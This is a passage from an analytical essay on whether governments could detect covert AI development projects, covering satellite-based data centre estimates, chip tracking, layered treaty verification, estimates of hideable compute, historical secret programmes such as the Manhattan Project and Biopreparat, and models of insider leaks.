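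Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. A 100-megawatt site cooled only by evaporating water would need about 3.6 million litres a day, which the local water company would notice. Sites that use air instead need rows of large outdoor fans. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and drones with thermal cameras can help show whether it is running. None of this shows whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a legal one.

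Construction usually gives observers some warning. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Planning officials, contractors, neighbours and anyone who buys satellite images can see the work. They may not learn who will use the building, though, and a project that moves into an existing building leaves fewer signs.

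Finally, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a large data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power its computing equipment uses. Hardware accounts for $26 billion of this, and buildings, land and utilities for the rest. At that rate, even a 100-megawatt site would cost nearly $4 billion, which banks, auditors and tax officials would find hard to overlook. But a government could pay for one from a secret budget.

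| Trace | What a domestic regulator can use | What a foreign observer can use | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Makers' sales records, visits to buyers | Customs data, court cases, company registers | What the chips are running |
| Electricity | Utility accounts and meters | Images of substations and power plants | What the electricity is for |
| Heat | Water accounts, inspections, thermal cameras | Satellite images of fans and cooling towers | Whether the computing is legal |
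| Construction | Permits, plans, site visits | Satellite images, news reports | Who will use the building |
| Money | Tax records, bank records, audits | Published accounts | What the buyer intends to do |

### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

Epoch AI's public database is a good guide to how much an outsider can see. Epoch's researchers usually first hear of a site through a company announcement, a news report, social media or another database. They then estimate the site's power, chips and cost from satellite images, permits and company statements.

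From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers identify one by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. When the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's data centres.

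The cooling equipment tells them roughly how much power the site can use. They studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how the capacity of a unit depends on features such as the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Allowing for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies, gives an estimate of the IT power. Dividing this by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives an estimate of the number of chips.

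The method can produce large errors if the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

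In late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the four sites with the most compute and for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The last column shows power divided by compute.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
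| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A hidden project would therefore need more and more hardware to keep up with the frontier, but not if it aimed only for last year's capabilities.

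### The estimate for Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and a few public documents to reconstruct the history of the Horinger site, in a country where the researchers cannot demand records or inspect anything. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, so an observer had about 20 months' warning. Two more AI buildings were running by August 2026.

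Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe signs that the data center was operating. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts". Satellites often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan appears in a slightly different position in each colour. Cars were also parked outside one of the buildings.

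The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that this zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out. Anyone who had counted only the buildings would have overestimated the site's AI capacity.

Cottier and Bye estimated that the four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts of IT power. One of the four was not yet running, and the area's data centres reportedly fill only about 76 per cent of their racks, which leaves about 170 megawatts in use. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. This gave about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2.

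The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. That is narrow enough to show that Horinger is far behind the largest American sites, but too wide to check a declaration. If Huawei declared 81,000 H100e and had 100,000, nobody could tell from these images.

Huawei also wasn't hiding the Horinger site. The land clearing followed an official ceremony, and a local government announced the completion of the fourth building. Horinger is therefore a good test of whether outsiders can measure a data centre, but a much weaker test of whether they can find a secret one.

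### Sites that observers miss

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Its 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, which relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports, covered 10 to 20 per cent of capacity. The higher coverage suggests that satellite images and permits help considerably, although the two datasets differ somewhat in scope.

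Some of the missing half is left out only because the researchers chose to concentrate on large, recent sites. They also say that some data centres are too obscure for them to find, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. At the efficiencies in the table above, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 48,000 H100e with Huawei's chips, or nearly 120,000 with those at Colossus 2. A site that is small by the database's standards can therefore train a model far above the draft treaty's limit.

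AI companies rent compute from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret arrangements, so researchers sometimes cannot tell who is using even a well-studied data centre, or how much of it they use. A covert project that rented part of a legal data centre would change little in satellite images, though a domestic regulator could ask the owner who was paying.

An intelligence agency has better images than Epoch AI can buy and can intercept communications. But its targets would try to avoid notice, while most of the companies in Epoch AI's database announce their projects or have to file public permits. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

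### Why Scher and colleagues would track chips

Scher and colleagues prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. A thousand H100s, for example, use about a megawatt of electricity and cost $31 million. Very many ordinary businesses use that much electricity, and from outside, their premises can look the same as a small data centre. Far fewer spend that much on AI chips, so the purchase is a much more specific sign of an AI project than the building is, and the regulator can find it in the records of a few sellers.

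Tracking chips also gives the regulator a total to check against. If the makers sold a million chips and inspectors can account for only 980,000, 20,000 are missing, even if nobody knows where they are. A search for buildings provides no such total, because the regulator doesn't know how many there are to find.

The smuggling of AI chips past American export controls shows how hard they can be to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half left no direct public evidence.

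But America was trying to control chips after they had left its territory, often after several resales. A state has much more power over owners at home, though it also has to count chips that people bought before the law existed, which may have changed hands without any record.

Regulators could also try to track the chips themselves. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly favour location verification, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses it as a way to enforce export controls. One version would time how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a computer in a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it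 is in. A disconnected chip cannot reply, and the regulator would then have to find out whether it was hidden or broken.

### Combining several kinds of check

A tracked chip in a known building can still be used for forbidden work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore say that inspectors have to check both that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their proposals would not catch small experiments.

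One proposal has six layers of verification. The first uses security features built into the chips, which could record what each chip had done. The second uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. The third uses sensors to take measurements such as the chips' power use. If a declared training run accounts for only two-thirds of the computing that the power readings imply, the owner has to explain the rest. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

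Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Epoch AI's findings are consistent with this, since a satellite can measure a known data centre fairly well but cannot show what its chips are doing.

Several layers of detection are better than one because a project has to get past all of them. If each layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a project in a given year, three layers would have a 66 per cent chance of exposing it, and six an 88 per cent chance. Real layers would not be fully independent. For example, a small, loyal team would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

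The verification layers would also not be equally useful against a hidden site. Inspectors cannot attach a tap or a sensor to a chip they have not found, so those devices mainly help make sure that every known chip is doing declared work. Finding the site would depend more on chip records, informants and intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, while the technical ones can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress on them.

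### How much compute a government could hide

The most explicit estimate of what could escape such checks accompanies *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which America and China agree to slow AI development. It assumes that both sides are competent, that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts, and that America carries out the project's recommended policies well. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without America getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, though America might still have strong suspicions.

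The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. In the scenario itself, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

The share is so small largely because the authors expect the world's stock of chips to grow enormously. Today, a project with half a million H100e would be only a little smaller than the fifth-largest site in Epoch AI's database. It would need about 425 megawatts of IT power and cost about $16 billion at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or need about a gigawatt and cost about $40 billion with the chips at Horinger. Chips should be more efficient by 2029, but a project of this size would still be an industrial undertaking that few organisations other than governments could pay for.

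The AI Futures Project's estimate is plausible if production grows as fast as the scenario assumes and the new chips are under control from the start. Customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100e by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled to China was about 4 per cent of the total, three times the top of the project's range. But the same chips would be only a third of one per cent of the stock in 2029, and the agreement would give inspectors powers that American export officials lack, including access to the factories. If the agreement came early, while older and less well-documented chips still made up much of the world's stock, the hidden share could be considerably larger.

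### What that would mean for speed

About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development. The covert project would therefore have 1/200 of the compute that open research has. It would be less than 200 times slower, because researchers with less compute choose their experiments more carefully and because progress also depends on ideas.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems, would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute for research, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relation held for larger cuts, a project with 1/*r* of the compute would be about *r*^0.78 times slower, since 10^0.78 is about 6. The table applies this to several amounts of hidden compute, compared with the 100 million H100e that open research would have.

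| Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of world total | Times slower, best guess | Times slower, 80% interval applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 126 | 29 to 274 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 | 18 to 120 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 | 10 to 44 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16 | 7 to 25 |

With 500,000 H100e, the covert project would need about 62 years to make the progress that unrestricted developers would make in one. With 2.8 million, it would need about 16 years. This roughly matches the AI Futures Project's own conclusion, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a government that had hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

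These numbers depend on a rule that describes a tenfold cut, and nobody has tested whether it holds for a 200-fold one. They also assume that the covert project gets no outside help. New methods spread much more easily than chips, and in *AI 2040* all AI research is public, so a secret team could read it. The scenario therefore heavily restricts progress in methods and lets legal developers improve their models mainly by adding compute. A secret team might also steal a finished model or train its own model on the answers of a better one. Larsen lists both among the questions that need more research.

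A covert project that is 62 times slower than open research falls further behind as long as legal developers keep improving their models. But if the law stops everyone else, even at that speed the covert project could eventually have the most advanced AI in the world. A state enforcing a strict ban therefore has to find smaller projects than a state managing a slowdown.

Larsen says that many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that they still have "substantial uncertainty". Most of their doubt about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. They think a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be found eventually, but they are less sure of this than that it would be slow. Larsen expects that further work could improve the analysis significantly.

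### What changes within one country

The AI Futures Project's estimate is for one government hiding chips from another. It probably understates how easily a state could find chips hidden by a private group, which has no control over customs officers, utilities, tax inspectors or the police.

Domestic officials can also compare records that a foreign observer never sees together. Suppose a warehouse uses 30 megawatts, has a new grid connection and belongs to a company that reports almost no income. These facts don't prove that it houses an AI project, since it might be a bitcoin mine. But in many countries they might be enough for a warrant, and an inspector could then find out in an afternoon. Inspecting the building is far less intrusive than reading the messages of everyone who works nearby.

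The advantage disappears when the state owns the project, since a defence ministry might be exempt from ordinary permits and pay from a classified budget. Foreign satellites could still photograph the cooling towers, and employees might reveal the project.

A cluster of a few dozen chips uses too little power to stand out, so physical traces are much more useful for enforcing a limit on large-scale training than a ban on research that needs only small experiments.

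### Testing how well detection works

Epoch AI has compared its measurements with independent figures. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But the researchers had already found all of these sites, and the larger uncertainty is whether a hidden site would be found at all.

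A government could measure that with a blind test. It would use utility accounts and inspections to compile a complete list of the data centres in one region, and keep the list secret. A separate team would then search the region using only the information a foreign observer would have. The test would show what share of sites of each size the team found, how many ordinary warehouses it wrongly flagged, and how long the work took. Repeating the test with customs data or drone images would show how much each source added.

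Comparing the lists of two search teams could help to estimate how many sites both had missed. Suppose one team uses satellite images and finds 80 sites, another uses chip records and finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists. The second team has found 70 per cent of the first team's sites. If it has also found 70 per cent of all sites, there are about 100. The teams have found 94 between them, so about six remain. This works only if the two methods miss different sites. A well-hidden site would probably escape both, so the true number could be higher.

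The claim that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips is easier to check. A regulator could pick 1,000 chips at random from chipmakers' sales records and try to find each one. If 15 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between about 0.8 and 2.5 per cent. An American or Chinese agency could do this for chips sold in its own country without waiting for a treaty.

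The hardest test would use sites whose operators were trying to avoid notice. A government could ask a few cooperating companies to set up small data centres known only to a handful of senior officials, and see whether its regulator found them. If the regulator found all of 30 such sites, the government could be about 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than one in ten sites of that kind. The test would show less about whether the regulator could find a rival state's military project, which would have more money, better security and years to prepare.

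## How past secret programmes were found out, and what secrecy cost them

A hidden AI project needs people as well as chips, and people change jobs, stop publishing, complain to their superiors and sometimes defect. Three secret programmes of very different sizes give some idea of how these actions can expose a project and how secrecy affects the work.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came under the US Army in 1942 and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. It had to stay secret for about three years, until the United States dropped the first bomb on Japan in August 1945.

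Nuclear physicists had started to withhold papers even earlier. During the war, anyone could read in TIME that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship". So little open research remained that *The Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, was serving as a senior lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that year that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

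Flyorov was right, but he could not tell from missing articles where the project was or how far it had got. Spies supplied that information. A Soviet agent in London had passed on a British report about the bomb in 1941, before Flyorov wrote his letter, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb from inside the Los Alamos laboratory. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* claims that a conversation with Niels Bohr in November 1945 supplied the last missing information. That seems doubtful, because Bohr had told Western officials that the Soviets had approached him, and his answers mostly covered what the American government had already published. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in 1949.

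Germany, whose own research had prompted the Manhattan Project, learned far less about it than the Soviet Union did. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it. The project thus stayed hidden from its main enemy despite employing more than 100,000 people, but leaked to an ally that had sympathisers with access to its secrets.

The Manhattan Project kept most of its workers ignorant of its purpose, which slowed some of the work and made some of it dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos, who ran calculations without knowing what they were for, took nine months to solve three problems. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. He also gave some credit to better ways of organising the calculations, so secrecy does not account for the whole ninefold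 difference. Feynman also recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know that storing too much enriched uranium together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. The Army had to relax its secrecy so that he could explain the danger.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, in April 1972. Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that the country was already violating the treaty's most important provisions. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation, to hide a large new weapons programme.

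Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that at its height Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites, and that military laboratories employed another 15,000. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of the sites.

The programme left one very visible trace in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. That November, a Russian-language magazine reported an explosion at a military facility. Western agencies alleged a breach of the treaty. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Some Western experts found the meat story plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth only 13 years after the accident.

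Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat's sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected in 1992. Davis writes that the two governments became certain enough to challenge Russia openly about its continuing work only after Alibekov defected.

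Davis blames Western governments for much of the delay. After America gave up its biological weapons in 1969, these governments closed intelligence desks and moved experts to other jobs. Even after the Sverdlovsk leak, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". An agency looking for secret AI projects could make the same mistake by disbanding its specialists after a few quiet years.

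Secrecy also kept people inside the programme from understanding or correcting it. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he did not know his work violated the treaty (The Guardian, 2001). At Sverdlovsk, workers had complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and missed maintenance checks. After the leak, senior officers learned what had happened, but nobody told the city's officials or the defence ministry in Moscow. An outside safety inspector might have acted on the complaints, but none could know that the laboratory handled weapons.

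The effect of secrecy on the programme's scientific progress is harder to judge. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that Soviet scientists at three institutes took 20 years to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. It uses the example to show how much laboratory work depends on practical skill, and does not say that secrecy caused the delay. The programme still produced weapons on an enormous scale.

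### British public-key cryptography

A handful of people at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept their discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys to everyone in an army was slow and expensive. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anybody can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret the key needed to decrypt it.

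Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls that the idea of non-secret encryption came to him in bed one night and that he proved it possible in a few minutes. He wrote it up for his colleagues in 1970, but he was not strong in number theory and could not find a practical method. The agency's best mathematicians spent three years trying and could not find one either. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, reports that Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had just joined from Cambridge, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in half an hour. Malcolm Williamson found a second method the following year.

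GCHQ made little use of the discovery, partly because computers were still too slow. It also declined to patent the methods, because a patent would have revealed them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in California independently proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published essentially Cocks's method in 1977. A company selling that method was bought for $200 million in 1996. GCHQ revealed its part in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died.

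Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without understanding its significance, since soldiers mostly communicate within a chain of command, while businesses and private citizens often need to send secure messages to strangers. The military had asked Ellis to work on managing keys, so Schneier goes too far when he adds that the British did not see the idea as a solution to that problem. But by his account they did not think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Ellis seems to have agreed that GCHQ had made less of the idea. When Diffie, who had heard a rumour, visited him in 1982, Ellis told him that "you people did much more with it than we did".

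This case should worry a state trying to ban AI research. The discovery needed no special equipment, perhaps a few dozen people knew about it, and GCHQ lost control of the timing only because outsiders had the same idea. Outsiders rediscovered Cocks's method in four years, so a state that suppressed a new way of training models might gain only a few years before somebody abroad found it.

### How likely insiders are to leak a secret

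Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the risk that insiders will expose a secret. He wanted to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not have lasted. He assumed that a single leak exposes the secret, that leaks happen independently, and that every insider has the same small probability *p* of causing one in a year, deliberately or by accident. If *N* people know the secret, the chance *L* that it comes out within *t* years is:

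L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed each had a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for *p*.

- Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, which gives about 4.1 leaks per million people per year.
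- In the Tuskegee experiment, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. With 6,700 insiders, the rate is 4.2 per million.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory used unsound methods for about six years after one of its scientists first complained. With 500 insiders, the rate is 245 per million.

He then used the lowest rate, 4.09 per million, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For 5,000 people, φ is about 0.020, so over five years *L* is 1 − e^(−0.101), or about 10 per cent. If the rate were ten times as high, φ would be about 0.185 and *L* about 60 per cent. The table gives the chance of exposure within five years for projects of other sizes.

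| People who know the secret | 4.09 leaks per million a year | 40.9 per million | 245 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 60% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 99% | 99% |

Large projects look very likely to leak at the two higher rates, while a project of 50 people looks fairly safe at any of them. Informants also look much less reliable at these rates than they would if each member of a project had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, which is about 80 times Grimes's highest rate. At his highest rate, a project with 100 members would have only about a 2 per cent chance of exposure within a year. But people with a safe way to report, and perhaps a reward, may be more willing to come forward than those in his three cases.

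The formula is better for comparing projects of different sizes than for predicting what will happen to any one of them. The three rates differ by a factor of 60, and the numbers of insiders are rough guesses. Most of the National Security Agency's staff, for example, probably knew nothing about PRISM, and counting too many insiders makes *p* too low. The formula also treats φ, which can never exceed 1, as the expected number of leaks per year, so even a secret shared by a billion people would have only a 63 per cent chance of coming out within a year.

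Readers found another mistake within days of publication. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula that assumes constant risk in cases where the number of insiders falls over time. In some of his curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as insiders died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for those cases. The calculations above assume a constant number of insiders, so the correction does not change them.

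Biopreparat offers a rough check on the model. At the model's lowest leak rate, a secret known to 50,000 people has an even chance of coming out in less than four years, and a 94 per cent chance within 15. Biopreparat had run for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected. That could be luck, but many of its workers did not know the real purpose, and Soviet citizens who did know had great difficulty leaving the country or speaking to the press. The leak rate depends on the society and the safeguards around a project, as well as the number of people in it.

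### The secrets that never came out

All three of Grimes's cases became famous because somebody exposed them. He concedes that this may have made his estimate of *p* too high, but thinks his other cautious assumptions more than compensate. Nobody can check whether they do from exposed cases alone, because those exclude programmes that were never found.

Exposed programmes can give a misleading picture of secret programmes in general, because careless ones are more likely to be found out. Suppose a country runs 100 secret programmes for ten years. Half are careless, with a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year, and half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, about 45 of the careless programmes and about five of the careful ones would have been exposed. About 45 careful programmes would still be running in secret, but a historian who studied only the exposed programmes would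 conclude that nine in ten secret programmes were careless and that secrets rarely last.

The public knows about GCHQ's discovery only because the agency chose to release it. America's National Security Agency (NSA) had sometimes claimed to have found public-key cryptography first, but Schneier noted in 1998 that nobody outside the agency knew whether it had. Even official accounts of the British work conflict over who devised the 1973 method. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021) credits Ellis, who himself attributed it to Cocks.

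The history of exposed programmes is therefore good evidence about how secrets come out, but poor evidence about how often they do.

### What people could reveal about a hidden AI project

Flyorov's method would work less well on AI researchers today. Many of the best already work for companies that publish little about their methods, so their silence is normal. Others stop publishing because they move into management, start a company or have children. If a regulator followed 5,000 researchers, a tenth of them stopped publishing each year for ordinary reasons, and a covert project recruited 50 more in one year, only about 9 per cent of those who went quiet that year would be in the project.

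A research ban that forbade publishing better training methods would make the silence still less informative, because every law-abiding specialist would stop writing about them. A regulator would have to look for people who disappeared from professional life, with no new employer, no teaching and no papers on permitted subjects. Several co-authors who vanished in the same month would be more suspicious than one. Flyorov noticed that a whole field had gone quiet, which is much harder to explain innocently than one person's silence.

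Hiring leaves a similar trace. A project that recruited chip engineers, training specialists and security staff at the same time would look unusual, especially if it offered high salaries for vaguely described jobs. But many start-ups and defence contractors do the same. Biopreparat recruited a generation of Soviet biologists through the Academy of Sciences and the health ministry without attracting suspicion, because the jobs looked like ordinary civilian science. A domestic regulator could at least check payroll and tax records to see whether a company's staff matched its declared business.

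Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a rival state could combine signs like these with the physical ones. If the United States raced to build superintelligence, they think it probably couldn't hide how close it was, because China could watch its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity. This is a reasoned judgement rather than a finding from past cases, and it applies to a huge project near the frontier. It is less convincing for a project the size of GCHQ's.

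People inside a project can reveal what their colleagues are doing, which hiring and publication patterns cannot show. But the record suggests that many complain for years before anyone outside hears about it. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997. Peter Buxtun and others raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee experiment in the mid-1960s, but it became public only in 1972. Pasechnik repeatedly tried to move his research to civilian purposes before he defected.

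This is the best argument for a reporting channel outside the project's own chain of command. Someone working for an illegal private AI laboratory could call the regulator without leaving the country, but someone working for an intelligence agency might have to break secrecy laws to say anything, as Snowden did.

Insiders also need to know that they are doing something wrong. Pasechnik directed an institute and still took a long time to realise that he was breaking a treaty. A programmer who works on one part of a training system might not know that the whole project is illegal. A legal duty to tell every AI researcher what their project is for and which licence it holds would make such ignorance less common.

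### What secrecy would cost an AI project

A secret project can recruit only people it trusts, who accept the restrictions and whose absence will not attract attention. GCHQ lost three years because nobody working on Ellis's problem thought of the right piece of number theory. If Ellis had been free to publish, academic number theorists could have tried the problem at once. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme security measures, such as cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff intensively, to deter some talented researchers. But a state can offset this with money, status and good equipment. Davis writes that the Soviet programme could always draw on the best people.

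Dividing knowledge among teams makes leaks less damaging, but it also stops people from correcting each other's mistakes. An AI researcher who sees only her own part of a system may repeat an experiment another team has tried, or misread a strange result because she does not know how somebody else prepared the data.

Dividing knowledge between teams is especially harmful in biology, because much of a biologist's skill is hard to write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye describe two scientists who transplanted the same bacterial genome side by side, with the same reagents. The expert got 2,000 successful colonies and her colleague got 20. Software is easier to transfer, because one team can run an exact copy of another's code. Training a very large model probably also takes judgement that people learn on the job, but nobody has measured how much dividing that knowledge would slow an AI project.

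Secrecy would also make a hidden AI project less safe. The Oak Ridge staff did not understand the danger of the uranium they stored, and no outsider could act on the complaints at Sverdlovsk. A covert AI developer could not ask independent researchers to look for dangerous behaviour, as an open one can. It would have to rely on its own staff, who may not want to admit that the project has gone wrong. If an accident happened, the managers would also have a strong reason to hide it from the people best able to help. A state's ban might therefore reduce the amount of dangerous research but make the remaining projects more dangerous.

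Secrecy can also make it harder to challenge false reasons for running a project. After President Nixon publicly ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, some Soviet officials told colleagues that the Americans had merely moved it into universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks this false claim probably helped win support for the new Soviet programme, and that officials with no other information would have struggled to dispute it. People running a secret AI project could win funding in the same way, by falsely claiming that a rival was ahead.

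These disadvantages would come on top of a shortage of compute, since a government might be able to hide less than 1 per cent of the world's total. The combined effect would be smaller than the sum of the two, though, because a project with few chips also needs fewer staff. Covert researchers can also read everything that outsiders publish while sharing nothing themselves, an advantage Singh describes in the case of cryptography. A secret team therefore has less to discover for itself when more research continues in the open.

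If AI systems took over most of the research, many of the problems that secrecy causes for human staff would shrink. Every copy of a model could have access to all the project's results without being able to discuss them with outsiders. A staff of 50 might then do work that once needed 5,000. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance of a leak within five years would fall from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The project would still lack outside criticism, and this would probably matter more because fewer people would be checking what the systems did.

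### Whether a state would restrain its own secret programme

Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet state signed a treaty against biological weapons and then expanded its programme. Zilinskas describes a system in which almost nobody could object. The programme was classified above nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and even within the General Staff only a few people knew about it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military detail and left such decisions to the defence ministry, so there was essentially no political oversight.

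Yeltsin ordered the offensive programme to stop in 1992, after Pasechnik's defection, foreign pressure and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but outsiders could not confirm that all of it had ended. Western experts never got into the main military laboratories. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who say that no outsider knows what three of these laboratories have done since 1992. High-level Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

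Nixon's decision shows that a state can voluntarily give up a thriving weapons programme. When he ended the American programme, one plant could produce 650 tons of agent a month. No court or regulator forced him to end it, but his government had decided it did not need the weapons. Giving up something that a state's leaders still want is much harder. The Soviet reaction also shows that unverified restraint may not persuade a rival.

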